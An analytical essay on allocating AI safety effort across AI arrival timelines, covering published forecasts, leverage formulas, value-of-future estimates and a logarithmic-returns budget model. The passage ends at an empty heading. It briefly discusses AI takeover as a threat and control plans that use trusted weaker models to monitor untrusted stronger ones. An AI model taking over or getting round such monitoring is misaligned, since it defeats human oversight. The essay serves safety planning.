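# Spreading AI safety effort across short, medium and long AI timelines

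## Uncertain arrival dates and the safety work that depends on them

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, especially AI more capable than any that exists today. Much of its work has a deadline. A method for keeping a powerful system under human control helps only if it is ready before anyone builds the system, and the same is true of a law, an inspection regime or a newly trained researcher. Nobody knows when the deadline is. A funder who expects it in 2028 will pay for projects that finish in months, while one who expects it in 2045 has time to establish a new academic field.

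The deadline for safety work is the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the pace of technological progress. People in the field call their beliefs about the year it will arrive (its arrival date) their "timelines". Short timelines put arrival before 2030, medium timelines in the 2030s, and long timelines in 2040 or later. These terms used to refer to longer periods. Before ChatGPT, as the policy researcher Helen Toner has pointed out, people with short timelines expected advanced AI in 10 to 20 years, and people with long timelines saw no sign of it coming within 30. An estimate of 10 to 20 years now counts as long. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average expected wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across the board) fell from about 50 years to about 5 over a five-year period.

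### What counts as arrival

The philosopher Toby Ord gives three examples of AI that would qualify as transformative: AI that could take over from humanity if its aims diverged from ours, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold because plans that produce results after AI crosses it will probably be heavily disrupted, so safety work has to produce its results by roughly that date.

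These could be three separate events, years apart, and each is hard to date. Observers could argue for a long time over whether an AI "could" take over, and nobody can easily tell a permanently unemployable person from one who has merely lost a job. When a critic raised this problem and asked for something measurable, Ord answered that measurable milestones are precise about the wrong thing. For example, forecasting the year in which AI could replace 99 percent of today's fully remote jobs requires guessing how hard the last 1 percent will be to replace, including jobs that people reserve for a human for reasons of legal responsibility. Even then, the forecast doesn't show how that year relates to the deadline for safety work. Ord compares arrival to hikers climbing into cloud, who were right to bring a rope even though they can't name the step at which the mist became cloud.

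That seems a good defence of planning around a vague threshold, but it doesn't help someone compare two forecasts, because forecasters who name different years may agree about the future and be dating different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) lists several events they could be dating, including the arrival of a particular capability, AI taking over AI research with humans out of the loop, and the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change how things go. The point of no return matters most for safety work, and it may pass without anyone noticing.

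### How far apart the forecasts are

A timeline distribution is the set of probabilities one person assigns to possible arrival dates. The median is the year by which that person thinks arrival is as likely as not. The 80 percent interval leaves out a 10 percent chance of earlier arrival and a 10 percent chance of later arrival. Most published distributions peak in the next few years and have a tail lasting decades.

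Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast is much more uncertain than a single year suggests. Kokotajlo heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and was lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly improves itself. Many readers took 2027 as his prediction. Earlier in 2026, Ord reported Kokotajlo's distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, the median was 2030, and the 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord then grouped the probabilities by US presidential term: 28 percent in the present one, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that, and 24 percent later still. Even if people planned for the most likely term, Kokotajlo's estimates implied about a two in three chance that such AI would arrive outside it.

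Ord's own distribution is wider. He gives about a 10 percent chance of arrival within three years and a 20 percent chance within five, so a project that needs five years to take effect has an 80 percent chance of being in time. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which the AI Futures Project published on 10 November, gives the newest forecasts, and they are much earlier than Ord's. The table compares them with other forecasts made in 2026 or still current then, and lists the milestone for each.

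| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord, philosopher | AI that could take over if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that learns on the job as well as a human, for any white-collar work | Median 2032 |
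| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder: the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to code | 60% by January 2030; 80% by January 2035 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown |
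| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the author |

The milestone in the last row is essentially the one that Kokotajlo had given a 28 percent chance of being reached by January 2029. Most of the change happened within days. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, released a report on the AI company Anthropic, where four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Eli Lifland's median forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

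Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn METR's estimate into a date. One extrapolates linearly from the recent improvement in AI's research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, and gives July or September 2027. Another extrapolates how much faster Anthropic's staff say AI makes them, and gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to simulated histories that match METR's figure, gives a median of February 2027. These dates are close together, but they are far from independent because all of them rely on evidence from inside one company. Anthropic redacted the most important parts of that evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders can't check how well the data support the estimate.

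Others interpret the same month's developments differently. Mowshowitz thinks the update goes in the right direction but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam rejects the forecasters' method because it extrapolates from benchmark tasks, which tend to be tidy since a machine has to be able to score them. OpenAI and Google have released data on how their own staff use AI. Naam interprets it as showing that the tasks AI completes there are far shorter than the forecasts imply, and that the gap grew between June and October. Mother Jones found that even people who fear extreme risks from AI usually thought those risks were a few years away, not a few months.

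Planners also need to adjust the AI Futures forecasts for possible slowdowns. Since August, the group has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, with no pause by companies or governments. Someone who accepts a 60 percent chance of a milestone in 2027 on that assumption, but sees a 25 percent chance of a slowdown that would delay it past the end of the year, would plan with a probability of 0.6 × 0.75, or 45 percent.

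### Whether everyone should be this unsure

Ord thinks most people should have broad timelines, meaning a probability distribution that gives real weight to dates from the next few years to several decades away, instead of arguing over whether timelines are short or long.

The first premise is that well-informed people continue to disagree. Someone with a narrow distribution has to assume that peers who expect a different arrival date have almost no chance of being closer to the truth, but a true peer would be closer half the time. The experts also come from different fields, with kinds of evidence that no single person is well placed to judge. The second premise is that many of the experts, including Kokotajlo, are very unsure themselves. In 2023 he, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each forecast the year in which AI could replace 99 percent of remote jobs. Their medians were far apart,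 but their distributions had similar shapes and overlapped a good deal. Ord suggests that averaging the three is a reasonable approach.

The arithmetic of averaging shows what each premise contributes. If a person gives expert *i* a weight $w_i$, and that expert's distribution has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, then the blended distribution, with mean $\bar\mu$, has variance

$$\sum_i w_i\sigma_i^2 + \sum_i w_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2 .$$

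The first sum measures the experts' own uncertainty, and the second measures their disagreement. Suppose two equally weighted experts have mean forecasts of 4 and 20 years until arrival, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. The variance of the blend is 25 + 64 = 89, so its standard deviation is about 9.4 years, nearly double either expert's own. But part of the disagreement may only reflect different definitions. If one expert is forecasting automated AI research and the other the automation of all remote work, averaging their forecasts counts that difference as uncertainty about the arrival date.

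A broad distribution may not follow for somebody with strong evidence of their own. An engineer at an AI company, for example, may have seen results that outsiders have not. Suppose she gives 90 percent to arrival before 2030 while her peers average 30 percent. If she puts 80 percent of the weight on her own view, she ends at 78 percent, which leaves 22 percent for 2030 or later. To get that remainder down to 15 percent, she would have to give her own view about 92 percent of the weight. But she could reasonably object to averaging the views at all. If she has good reason to think the others would agree with her once they saw her evidence, their present opinion should hardly move her. Ord's first premise is about peers, and people who haven't seen that evidence may not be her peers on this question.

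The most relevant comparison is among people who share the same evidence, and the events of November 2026 allow a rough one. The AI Futures update gives forecasts from people who read the same report, use the same models and talk to each other constantly. Their estimates of the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 still ranged from 35 to 65 percent. Even the forecaster with the highest estimate left about a third of the probability for later years.

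These forecasters' record is a second reason to allow for error in their dates. Lifland's median for roughly this milestone moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 by that November, then became sharply earlier in response to the evidence of 2026. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, even the most aggressive of the group's model-based distributions gave less than 4 percent probability to the acceleration that the group inferred from METR's report in November. METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up either, despite its access to the evidence, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Because this last surprise was in the direction of earlier dates, it isn't in itself an argument for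 later ones, but it does suggest that forecasters this close to the evidence can be badly wrong about the next quarter, let alone the next decade.

Ord's conclusion therefore holds well for people who know the evidence only secondhand, including most funders. A weaker version holds for insiders, who may reasonably put much of their probability on a few years as long as they keep a substantial tail. One researcher who replied to Ord gave 25 percent to fully automated AI research within two and a half years and 50 percent within five, and said that deferring to other experts widened the distribution a little but didn't change what to do. People can thus agree on how broad the distribution is and still disagree about the plan. Ord wants governments to hedge more against early arrival and suspects that people already in the field may be neglecting late dates.

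### The world in 2027, 2035 and 2045

The arrival date matters for planning partly because the world around the technology will have changed by then. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, sketches three cases. Its milestone is fully automated AI research and development.

If companies build human-level AI by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American laboratories will very likely do it first, in a world much like today's. Governments and most industries outside software will have adopted little AI. The US government will have made no major investment in safety research, and there will be no binding international agreement on transformative AI. Further gains will probably come from better software, which can improve very quickly, leaving researchers little time to use human-level AI for safety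 research before far more capable systems replace it. The safety community will be fairly rich from investments in AI companies but will have too little time to spend most of the money usefully. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques suit this case best.

The situation in 2035 is much less settled. The United States will probably still lead, but China may have overtaken it if it can make its own advanced chips, and other companies or a government project may have replaced today's front-runners. AI at the present level or above will have had about a decade to spread, so both officials and propagandists will be used to it. Ord adds that China will by then have had 13 years to build its own chip industry in response to American export limits, and that double-digit unemployment could have transformed the politics of regulation. Supporting candidates for state or junior national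 office makes sense on this timeline because they have time to reach more influential posts, but it does almost nothing on a 2027 timeline.

If the arrival date is 2045, Forethought considers China and the United States about equally likely to lead. The safety community would have had about twenty more years to gather resources and understand the problem, but it may have few good uses for its money if the field has grown crowded or AI development has moved to China. Progress after automation would probably also be slower. Software can be improved faster than chips can be designed or chip factories built, and Forethought expects AI to automate the faster work first. Progress after a late arrival would be more likely to depend on the slower work, so people might have a great deal of human-level AI labour to use during the transition. Developing a strong AI safety community in China suits this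 scenario because it takes many years and Chinese attitudes to safety would matter more.

These descriptions are judgements, and the later ones are bound to be less certain, but the contrast between the projects doesn't depend on the details. A grant to a first-time candidate for a state legislature can't also pay for an emergency plan, and a researcher who spends next year writing that plan can't spend it building up a field in China. How much to give each project depends on how probable its date is and on leverage, meaning how much good an extra unit of effort does if that date is correct. The funder has to divide a fixed stock of money and people before knowing which of several possible dates is correct.

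## Weighing each arrival date by probability and by what work can achieve

The value of preparing for a given arrival date depends on how likely that date is and on how much the work would achieve if it proved correct. Dividing money and people by probability alone, so that a date with a 30 percent chance gets 30 percent of the effort, ignores that the same effort may achieve far more at one date than at another. Suppose AI is half as likely to arrive in 2028 as in 2038, but an extra researcher would do three times as much good in the 2028 case. A researcher preparing for 2028 would then do 50 percent more expected good than one preparing for 2038, even though 2038 is more likely.

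### Probability times leverage

The weight of a scenario is its probability multiplied by its leverage. For an arrival date *t* with probability $p_t$ and leverage $L_t$, the weight is

$$w_t = p_t \times L_t .$$

Leverage depends on how tractable the problem is, how neglected it is, and how much is worth saving:

$$L_t \propto \frac{T_t \times V_t}{E_t} .$$

$T_t$ is tractability, or how much progress effort makes on the problem. Defining it as the fall in the chance of disaster when total effort rises by 1 percent avoids counting neglectedness twice. $E_t$ is the effort that others will have put in by the time they need a solution. When $E_t$ is smaller, the scenario is more neglected, and one more person raises total effort by a larger percentage. $V_t$ is how good the future would be if the disaster didn't happen.

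An example with invented numbers shows how these combine. Suppose the disaster is an AI takeover, and AI has a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2028 and a 40 percent chance of arriving in 2038. Others will have put in 5,000 researcher-years by 2028 and 20,000 by 2038, and 1 percent more effort lowers the risk equally in both cases. The future is worth 30 percent more if AI arrives later. An extra researcher-year is four times as large a percentage of the total in the early case, so early leverage is 4/1.3, or about 3.1 times, the later leverage. Halving that for the lower probability still gives the early date about 1.5 times the weight. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt used similar reasoning to argue that people may be underinvesting in early AI scenarios, even though these are relatively unlikely.

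Each date's weight measures the relative value of the next unit of effort aimed at that date. How to split a whole budget also depends on how quickly returns diminish, because a funder whose returns never diminished would put everything on the date with the highest weight.

### Levin's leverage-adjusted distribution

Trevor Levin gives each period a numerical weight in *Timelines to what?* (2026), from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. He thinks planners focus too much on when AI reaches some capability. The decisions that matter most for how AI turns out will probably fall on both sides of that date, and some have probably happened already. Others will come around the time AI first becomes able to cause human extinction, and if people survive that period, they will still have to decide what to use AI for. He therefore weights each period by its share of "decision importance"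 instead of the probability that AI arrives in it.

A period's probability can differ a lot from its importance for decisions. Levin largely defers on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, who told Ord there was a 25 percent chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years, or by around September 2028. Yet Greenblatt endorsed putting only about 15 percent of decision importance before 2029. Another 25 percent falls in 2029–2032, 20 percent in 2033–2036, and the remaining 40 percent in later years.

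Levin then multiplies each period's share of decision importance by an estimate of leverage. The multiplier is 3 for work on the period before 2029, 1 for the two middle periods, and 1/3 for the period after 2036. The products are 45, 25, 20 and 13.3, or 44, 24, 19 and 13 percent of their total. The period after 2036 gets the smallest weight, although it had the largest share of decision importance.

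Levin warns that the multipliers may be completely wrong. He crudely adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal Coefficient Giving survey from 2024, and he finds the arguments for larger ratios about as good as those for smaller ones. The table keeps his shares of decision importance and changes only the multipliers.

| Multiplier before 2029 | Multiplier after 2036 | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
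|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 1/1.5 | 24% | 27% | 21% | 28% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 32% | 26% | 21% | 21% |
| 3 (Levin) | 1/3 (Levin) | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| 5 | 1/5 | 59% | 20% | 16% | 6% |

With multipliers of 1.5 and 1/1.5, the early share falls to about 24 percent and the period after 2036 is again the largest. The early period becomes the largest only when its multiplier exceeds about 1.67. The result therefore depends mostly on the multipliers, which are based on a survey that asked about something else. They change the ratio between the first and last periods by a factor of nine, more than most disagreements about timelines would.

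The shares of decision importance matter too. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecasts might put 30 percent of decision importance before 2029 instead of 15. If the other shares shrink in proportion and Levin's multipliers stay the same, the early period ends up with 65 percent.

The calculation also has a mismatch, because the shares describe when decisions happen, while the arguments for the multipliers are about when AI arrives. If AI arrives in 2034, a decision made in 2028 still belongs to the first period, even though people have six more years to notice the problem and work on it. Applying a multiplier of 3 to everything before 2029 gives that decision the same weight as if AI were about to arrive. A more careful version would estimate leverage separately for each combination of decision date and arrival date, but nobody has the data to make those estimates with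 much confidence.

A specific choice can be less sensitive than the percentages. Levin considers someone who could start an entry-level policy job in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree. The degree would make that person 40 percent more effective from then until the end of 2036. If transformative AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033, the two options would achieve the same amount, since seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness.

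By shares of decision importance alone, the degree comes out slightly ahead. The person who starts at once is working for 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points of importance, while the graduate is working for 45 points, which the 40 percent boost raises to 63. Levin's multiplier triples the first 15 points, which puts starting at once ahead by 90 to 63. Starting at once is better with any early multiplier above 1.2, including the much weaker multiplier of 1.5. This assumes that the first 15 points all fall within the two years of study. If a third of them fell before 2027, the multiplier would have to exceed 1.8.

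### Reasons to expect more leverage on early dates

Levin draws his case for high early leverage from Greenblatt, who thinks most people working on AI safety should focus on short timelines. One of Greenblatt's reasons is that short timelines are more neglected. If AI takes longer to arrive, many more people, including heads of government, will probably turn to the problem, and existing projects will have longer to succeed.

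He also expects early scenarios to be more tractable because less will have changed. People preparing for AI to arrive in 2028 can guess fairly well which companies will build it, which techniques they will use and which politicians will be in office. Researchers may also think more clearly about a risk that is close and concrete. Early arrival also seems more dangerous to him, and he thinks most kinds of work achieve more where the danger is greater. He adds that work aimed at early dates usually keeps much of its value if AI arrives later.

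The size of the neglectedness effect depends on how quickly effort grows. According to Forethought, the effective altruism community, which has supplied much of the field's money and staff, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. At those rates, annual effort would be about 2.1 to 6 times as large in 2035 as in 2027. Growth of about 15 percent a year would triple it, so neglectedness alone could plausibly explain Levin's early multiplier. But the range is wide, and governments could raise their spending far more quickly than donors could.

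The chooser's own resources can also grow, since money that a funder doesn't spend in 2027 can earn a return and a researcher can train others. If total effort grows sixfold by 2035 while a funder's investments grow by 10 percent a year, a dollar saved in 2027 will have become $2.14, and neglectedness will favour the early date by a factor of 2.8 instead of 6. If the funder's money grew as fast as everyone else's effort, this advantage would disappear. This is one reason Forethought thinks the case for focusing on early dates is stronger for experienced people who can start work at once than for funders.

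The tractability argument has exceptions too. In *What timelines to act on*, the researcher Oscar Delaney agrees that an early arrival is more predictable, but he points out that the Trump administration may be unusually unlikely to listen to advocates of AI safety regulation. Knowing who holds power is less useful to these advocates if those people won't act, so they may have better prospects if AI arrives under a later government. The predictability argument still seems fairly strong for technical researchers inside today's leading companies, since they already have access to systems that resemble the ones they need to make safe.

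The relationship between danger and leverage isn't as simple as "more danger, more leverage". Suppose a unit of effort improves the odds of avoiding takeover by a fixed small percentage. If the risk of takeover is *R*, the effect on the probability is proportional to

$$R(1-R),$$

which is largest when the risk is 50 percent. At a risk of 20 percent it equals 0.16, and at 50 percent it equals 0.25. If early arrival raises the risk from 20 to 50 percent, it thus raises the leverage of work by 56 percent. But at a risk of 95 percent the figure is only 0.0475. Somebody who thinks an early arrival is almost certainly fatal should expect their work to achieve little in that scenario, however great the danger.

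Delaney reasons along these lines and reaches opposite recommendations for optimists and pessimists. An optimist might give early arrival a 20 percent chance and put the risk of takeover at 40 percent if AI arrives early and 8 percent if it arrives later. The risk from early arrival is then 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 percent, and the risk from all later dates combined is 0.8 × 0.08, or 6.4 percent. Early arrival is unlikely but accounts for more than half the risk, so the optimist has reason to focus on it. A pessimist who expects disaster by default may reason that people survive mostly in worlds where AI took a long time to arrive, and prepare for those. Greenblatt acknowledges that his argument from danger depends on how high he thinks the risk is.

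Delaney thinks the reasons to focus on earlier dates are somewhat stronger overall. He suggests planning around the 30th percentile of one's timeline distribution, the date by which one sees a 30 percent chance of arrival. On Greenblatt's figures for automated AI research, that would be early 2029, about two years before his median of March 2031. Delaney calls this very simplistic and says that in theory people should weigh the effects of their work at every date. His adjustment is much milder than Levin's, which triples the importance of the period before 2029 and cuts the importance of the last period by two thirds.

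### What preventing a takeover is worth at each date

Neglectedness and tractability affect how much a project can reduce the risk of AI takeover, but the value of doing so also depends on how good the future will be if no takeover happens. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill estimated how good that future would be for Forethought in January 2026 and found that it, too, varies with the arrival date. Preventing an AI takeover achieves less if something else ruins the future, such as a small group using AI to seize power or countries fighting a war over it.

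Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a newsletter edition of the same research note, includes the formula behind this. Let $P$ be the probability of avoiding takeover and $K$ the value of the future if people avoid it, on a scale where 0 is the value after a takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. The subscript *b* marks what happens without the project and *x* what happens with it. For a given arrival date, the gain in expected value is

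$$\Delta EV = (P_x-P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x-K_b).$$

The left-hand term is the gain from making a takeover less likely. A project that cuts the risk by one percentage point is worth twice as much if a future without a takeover is twice as good. The right-hand term is the gain from improving that future.

To estimate $K_b$, Taylor and MacAskill assumed that nearly all the expected value comes from the chance of a future close to the best one possible. They broke this chance into steps, and each author guessed the probability of success at each step, given success at the earlier ones. Multiplying these probabilities gives the value of the future. They left out a final step, the chance of a near-best future once the dangers in the earlier steps are past, because they had no strong view on how it changes with the arrival date.

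| Step | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls almost all resources | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great-power war or an engineered pandemic | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values hold power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
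| People reflect well on their values and can bargain with those who differ | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| Published product | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill both estimate that preventing a takeover is worth most in 2035. On Taylor's figures, it is worth 29 percent more in 2035 than in 2027 and 93 percent more than in 2045. On MacAskill's, it is worth 54 percent more than in 2027 and 58 percent more than in 2045. Taylor's 93 percent appears to contain an arithmetical error, because the four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14. Correcting this would reduce the difference to about 75 percent.

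Taylor's estimates of the risk from concentrated power show why the middle date comes out best. For 2027, she gives the United States an 85 percent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate all other countries, and China a 10 percent chance. She puts the risk of a coup in a dominant United States at 22 percent, because very rapid progress would leave institutions little time to react, and the risk of extreme concentration of power under a dominant China at about 50 percent. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24 percent. By 2045, the American coup risk falls to 7 percent, but China's chance of dominance rises to 50 percent and the American chance falls to 35 percent, which brings the total to about 27 percent. The total for 2035 is lower, at about 21 percent, because coups are less likely than in 2027 and China is less likely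 to dominate than in 2045.

This depends heavily on Forethought's premise that China's prospects improve with time. Forethought points to the chance that China catches up in making advanced chips, and to its ability to expand industrial production, which would help if a late acceleration in AI came mainly from building more chips. These are reasonable grounds for expecting the American lead to shrink, but much weaker support for a particular figure such as 50 percent. A reader who expects the lead to last, or who thinks Chinese dominance would be less harmful than Forethought does, would expect a 2045 arrival to go better.

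Most of the difference between the dates comes from the judgements hardest to check. With only the first two steps in the table, 2035 comes out 4 percent above 2027 on Taylor's numbers and 6 percent above it on MacAskill's, and 8 and 10 percent above 2045. The rest comes from guesses about whose values will prevail and how well people will reflect on them. Taylor describes her numbers for both steps as "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about the last one. Someone who mainly cares that humanity avoids catastrophe and dictatorship, and who doesn't accept that nearly all value lies in a near-best future, has little reason to adjust leverage by 29 or 54 percent.

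Taylor and MacAskill say that the simplifying assumptions behind Forethought's estimate are too strong, and that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the highest value on short timelines. They first expected the future to be most valuable on long timelines, but changed their minds when they considered China's growing influence. They think the general point, that preventing a takeover is worth more in some scenarios than in others, matters more than the numbers.

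The general point is convincing. Setting probabilities aside, the estimates imply that someone should prefer working on 2027 to working on 2035 only if they can reduce takeover risk by at least 29 percent more in the earlier case on one estimate, or 54 percent more on the other. If Levin's multiplier of 3 describes how much more risk a person can reduce, it is well above both thresholds. Dividing it by the two ratios leaves 2.3 or 1.9. With a similar adjustment to the last period, the early share in Levin's distribution falls from 44 percent to 40 percent on Taylor's published figures or 35 percent on MacAskill's. The share after 2036 also falls, from 13 percent to 8 or 10 percent, and the two middle periods gain.

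If the early multiplier is 1.5, the same adjustment removes most or all of the early date's advantage. On Taylor's figures a 16 percent advantage remains, and on MacAskill's the early date becomes slightly worse than the middle one. The early share would then be about 23 percent on Taylor's figures or 19 percent on MacAskill's. These calculations may count some value twice, since what people mean by "decision importance" could already include how good the future would be. Forethought's estimates weaken the case for early takeover work but overturn it only if it was already marginal.

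### Improving a future without a takeover

The right-hand term of the formula covers projects that would improve the future even if there were no risk of takeover, such as preventing coups and helping societies reason well in the presence of persuasive AI. Such work only helps if humanity avoids takeover, so its value depends on $P$, the probability that takeover is avoided.

Suppose a project would raise the value of the future by 0.01 if takeover is avoided, and that the chance of avoiding takeover is 60 percent for arrival in 2027 and 90 percent for arrival in 2045. The project's expected value is then 0.006 for 2027 and 0.009 for 2045. It is worth 50 percent more at the later date because takeover is less likely.

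Forethought thinks survival is more likely if AI arrives later, because more people will have worked on the problem and fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity will have advanced for another 8 to 18 years. Forethought also expects slower AI progress after a late arrival, which would help because many plans for preventing takeover use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger, untrusted ones. These plans work less well if the stronger systems improve very rapidly.

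However, AI that arrives early might be easier to make safe, because it is more likely to be trained with today's method. Today's systems learn first from human writing, which gives them a detailed understanding of human values before developers train them to act on those values. A later system might be trained differently, such as by learning from scratch to win strategy games. Forethought considers this the best argument that takeover is less likely on short timelines, but still thinks the overall risk is probably lower on long ones.

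Forethought is less sure whether an individual project could improve the future more at a later date. People would understand the problems better by then, since researchers have analysed some of them, including coups that rely on AI, in depth only in the last few years. But many people in AI safety now work at the leading companies or know those who do. This gives unusual concerns, such as the welfare of digital minds, a better chance of a hearing than they might get from a government project or a Chinese company in 2045. Without a confident answer, Forethought relies on the higher chance of survival and tentatively recommends that people doing this kind of work focus on dates around 2045.

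That recommendation doesn't suit every project of this kind. On Taylor's own figures, the chance that the United States becomes dominant and then suffers a coup is 0.85 × 0.22, or about 19 percent, if AI arrives in 2027. For 2045 it is 0.35 × 0.07, or about 2.5 percent. A project that could remove the same fraction of that risk at either date would prevent more than seven times as much risk in 2027. The higher chance of avoiding takeover in 2045 could outweigh this only if the chance of avoiding it in 2027 were very low. Work to prevent American coups therefore looks more valuable on short timelines, while the argument for later dates applies better to broader efforts to improve how people reason and decide.

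The balance between early and late dates depends partly on how much of the field's work should aim to prevent takeover. Greenblatt says the counterargument he finds most sympathetic is that a large part of the work should aim at better futures, and that this work has more leverage on longer timelines. He doesn't currently accept either half, but he is very uncertain about both. A funder who accepts both could agree with him about takeover, use the same timeline distribution, and still give much more weight to the 2040s.

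## Diminishing returns as a reason to spread effort

If returns never fell, a funder should spend the whole budget on the timeline with the most expected good per dollar, even if the difference is slight. Suppose a dollar spent preparing for AI arriving in 2030 does 0.31 units of expected good and a dollar spent preparing for 2040 does 0.30. Every dollar moved from 2040 to 2030 gains 0.01 units, so the funder should move them all. Even great uncertainty about the arrival date doesn't change this, because the expected values already account for it.

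Returns usually do fall, though, because the first people to work on a problem can take the easiest and most valuable questions. Once the next dollar for 2030 would do less than 0.30 units of good, it should go to 2040 instead. At the best split, the last dollar does equal good at every date that gets any money, and a date gets nothing if even the first dollar there would do less. The funder in this calculation doesn't mind risk, and splits the money only because that does more expected good than spending it all on one date.

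In the earlier invented example of an AI takeover, others had put in 5,000 researcher-years by 2028 and 20,000 by 2038, and the early date had about 1.5 times the weight of the later one. If the value of another researcher-year is inversely proportional to the total, the early date loses its advantage once effort on it has grown by the same factor, to about 7,700 researcher-years. One researcher adds too little to change the advantage noticeably. A funder who can pay for 5,000 researcher-years should spend the first 2,700 on 2028 and then start funding work on both dates.

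### The rule for logarithmic returns

That example assumed logarithmic returns, as is usual in this literature. Under logarithmic returns, every doubling of total effort adds the same benefit, so going from 10 researchers to 20 helps as much as going from 100 to 200.

Let $E_t$ be the effort that others will have put into scenario *t* by its deadline, and $x_t$ what the funder adds. The scenario also has a target weight, which is its probability times its stakes times its tractability:

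$$a_t = p_t \times V_t \times T_t .$$

Tractability is still the effect of raising total effort by 1 percent. Under logarithmic returns this effect is the same however much effort there already is, so $a_t$ is a constant. A funder with budget *B* then chooses the amounts $x_t$, none of them negative, to maximise

$$\sum_t a_t \ln(E_t + x_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_t x_t = B .$$

An extra unit in scenario *t* is worth $a_t/(E_t+x_t)$. Setting this equal to the same number, $\lambda$, in every scenario that gets money gives

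$$E_t + x_t = \frac{a_t}{\lambda} .$$

Total effort on each funded scenario, including everyone else's, should therefore be proportional to the scenario's target weight. If nobody else were working on the problem, and two scenarios had equal stakes and tractability, the funder would split its budget in proportion to their probabilities, so a scenario with an 80 percent chance would get 80 percent of the money.

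Other people's effort can greatly change how a funder should divide its own. Suppose the target weights are 0.25 for short timelines, 0.45 for medium and 0.30 for long. Others will supply 20, 80 and 300 units of effort by the respective deadlines, and the funder has 100, for a total of 500. The target for long timelines is 30 percent of that, or 150 units. Others will already supply 300, which the funder can't redirect, so the funder should spend nothing on long timelines. That leaves 200 units to divide between short and medium in the ratio 25 to 45, or about 71 and 129. Others supply 20 and 80 of these, so the funder should spend about 51 units on short timelines and 49 on medium.

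The marginal values confirm this. The next unit is worth 0.25/71.4, or 0.0035, in the short scenario and 0.45/128.6, also 0.0035, in the medium one, but only 0.30/300, or 0.0010, in the long one. The long scenario therefore rightly gets nothing, even though its target weight is larger than the short scenario's.

How widely to spread effort also depends on the size of the budget. Before the funder spends anything, a unit is worth 0.0125 in the short scenario, 0.0056 in the medium one and 0.0010 in the long one. The first 24 units should all go to short timelines, so a donor with less than that has no reason to diversify. After that, short and medium share the money until the budget passes 600 units, when the long scenario gets its first unit.

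The zero for the long scenario is fairly secure if the inputs are anywhere near right. Its target weight would have to be 3.5 times as large to earn any of the 100 units, or others' effort would have to fall from 300 to below 86. But uncertainty about what others will do weakens it. If they are equally likely to supply 40 units or 560, the average is still 300, but the expected value of a unit is

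$$0.30 \times \left(\frac{0.5}{40} + \frac{0.5}{560}\right) \approx 0.0040 ,$$

which is above 0.0035. The funder should then put some money into long timelines, because an extra unit would be so valuable if the others failed to turn up.

The example also assumes that work for one of the three scenarios is useless in the others, and that the funder divides a single budget once. A funder who expects another 100 units in 2030 can reconsider the long scenario then.

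### Counting neglectedness once

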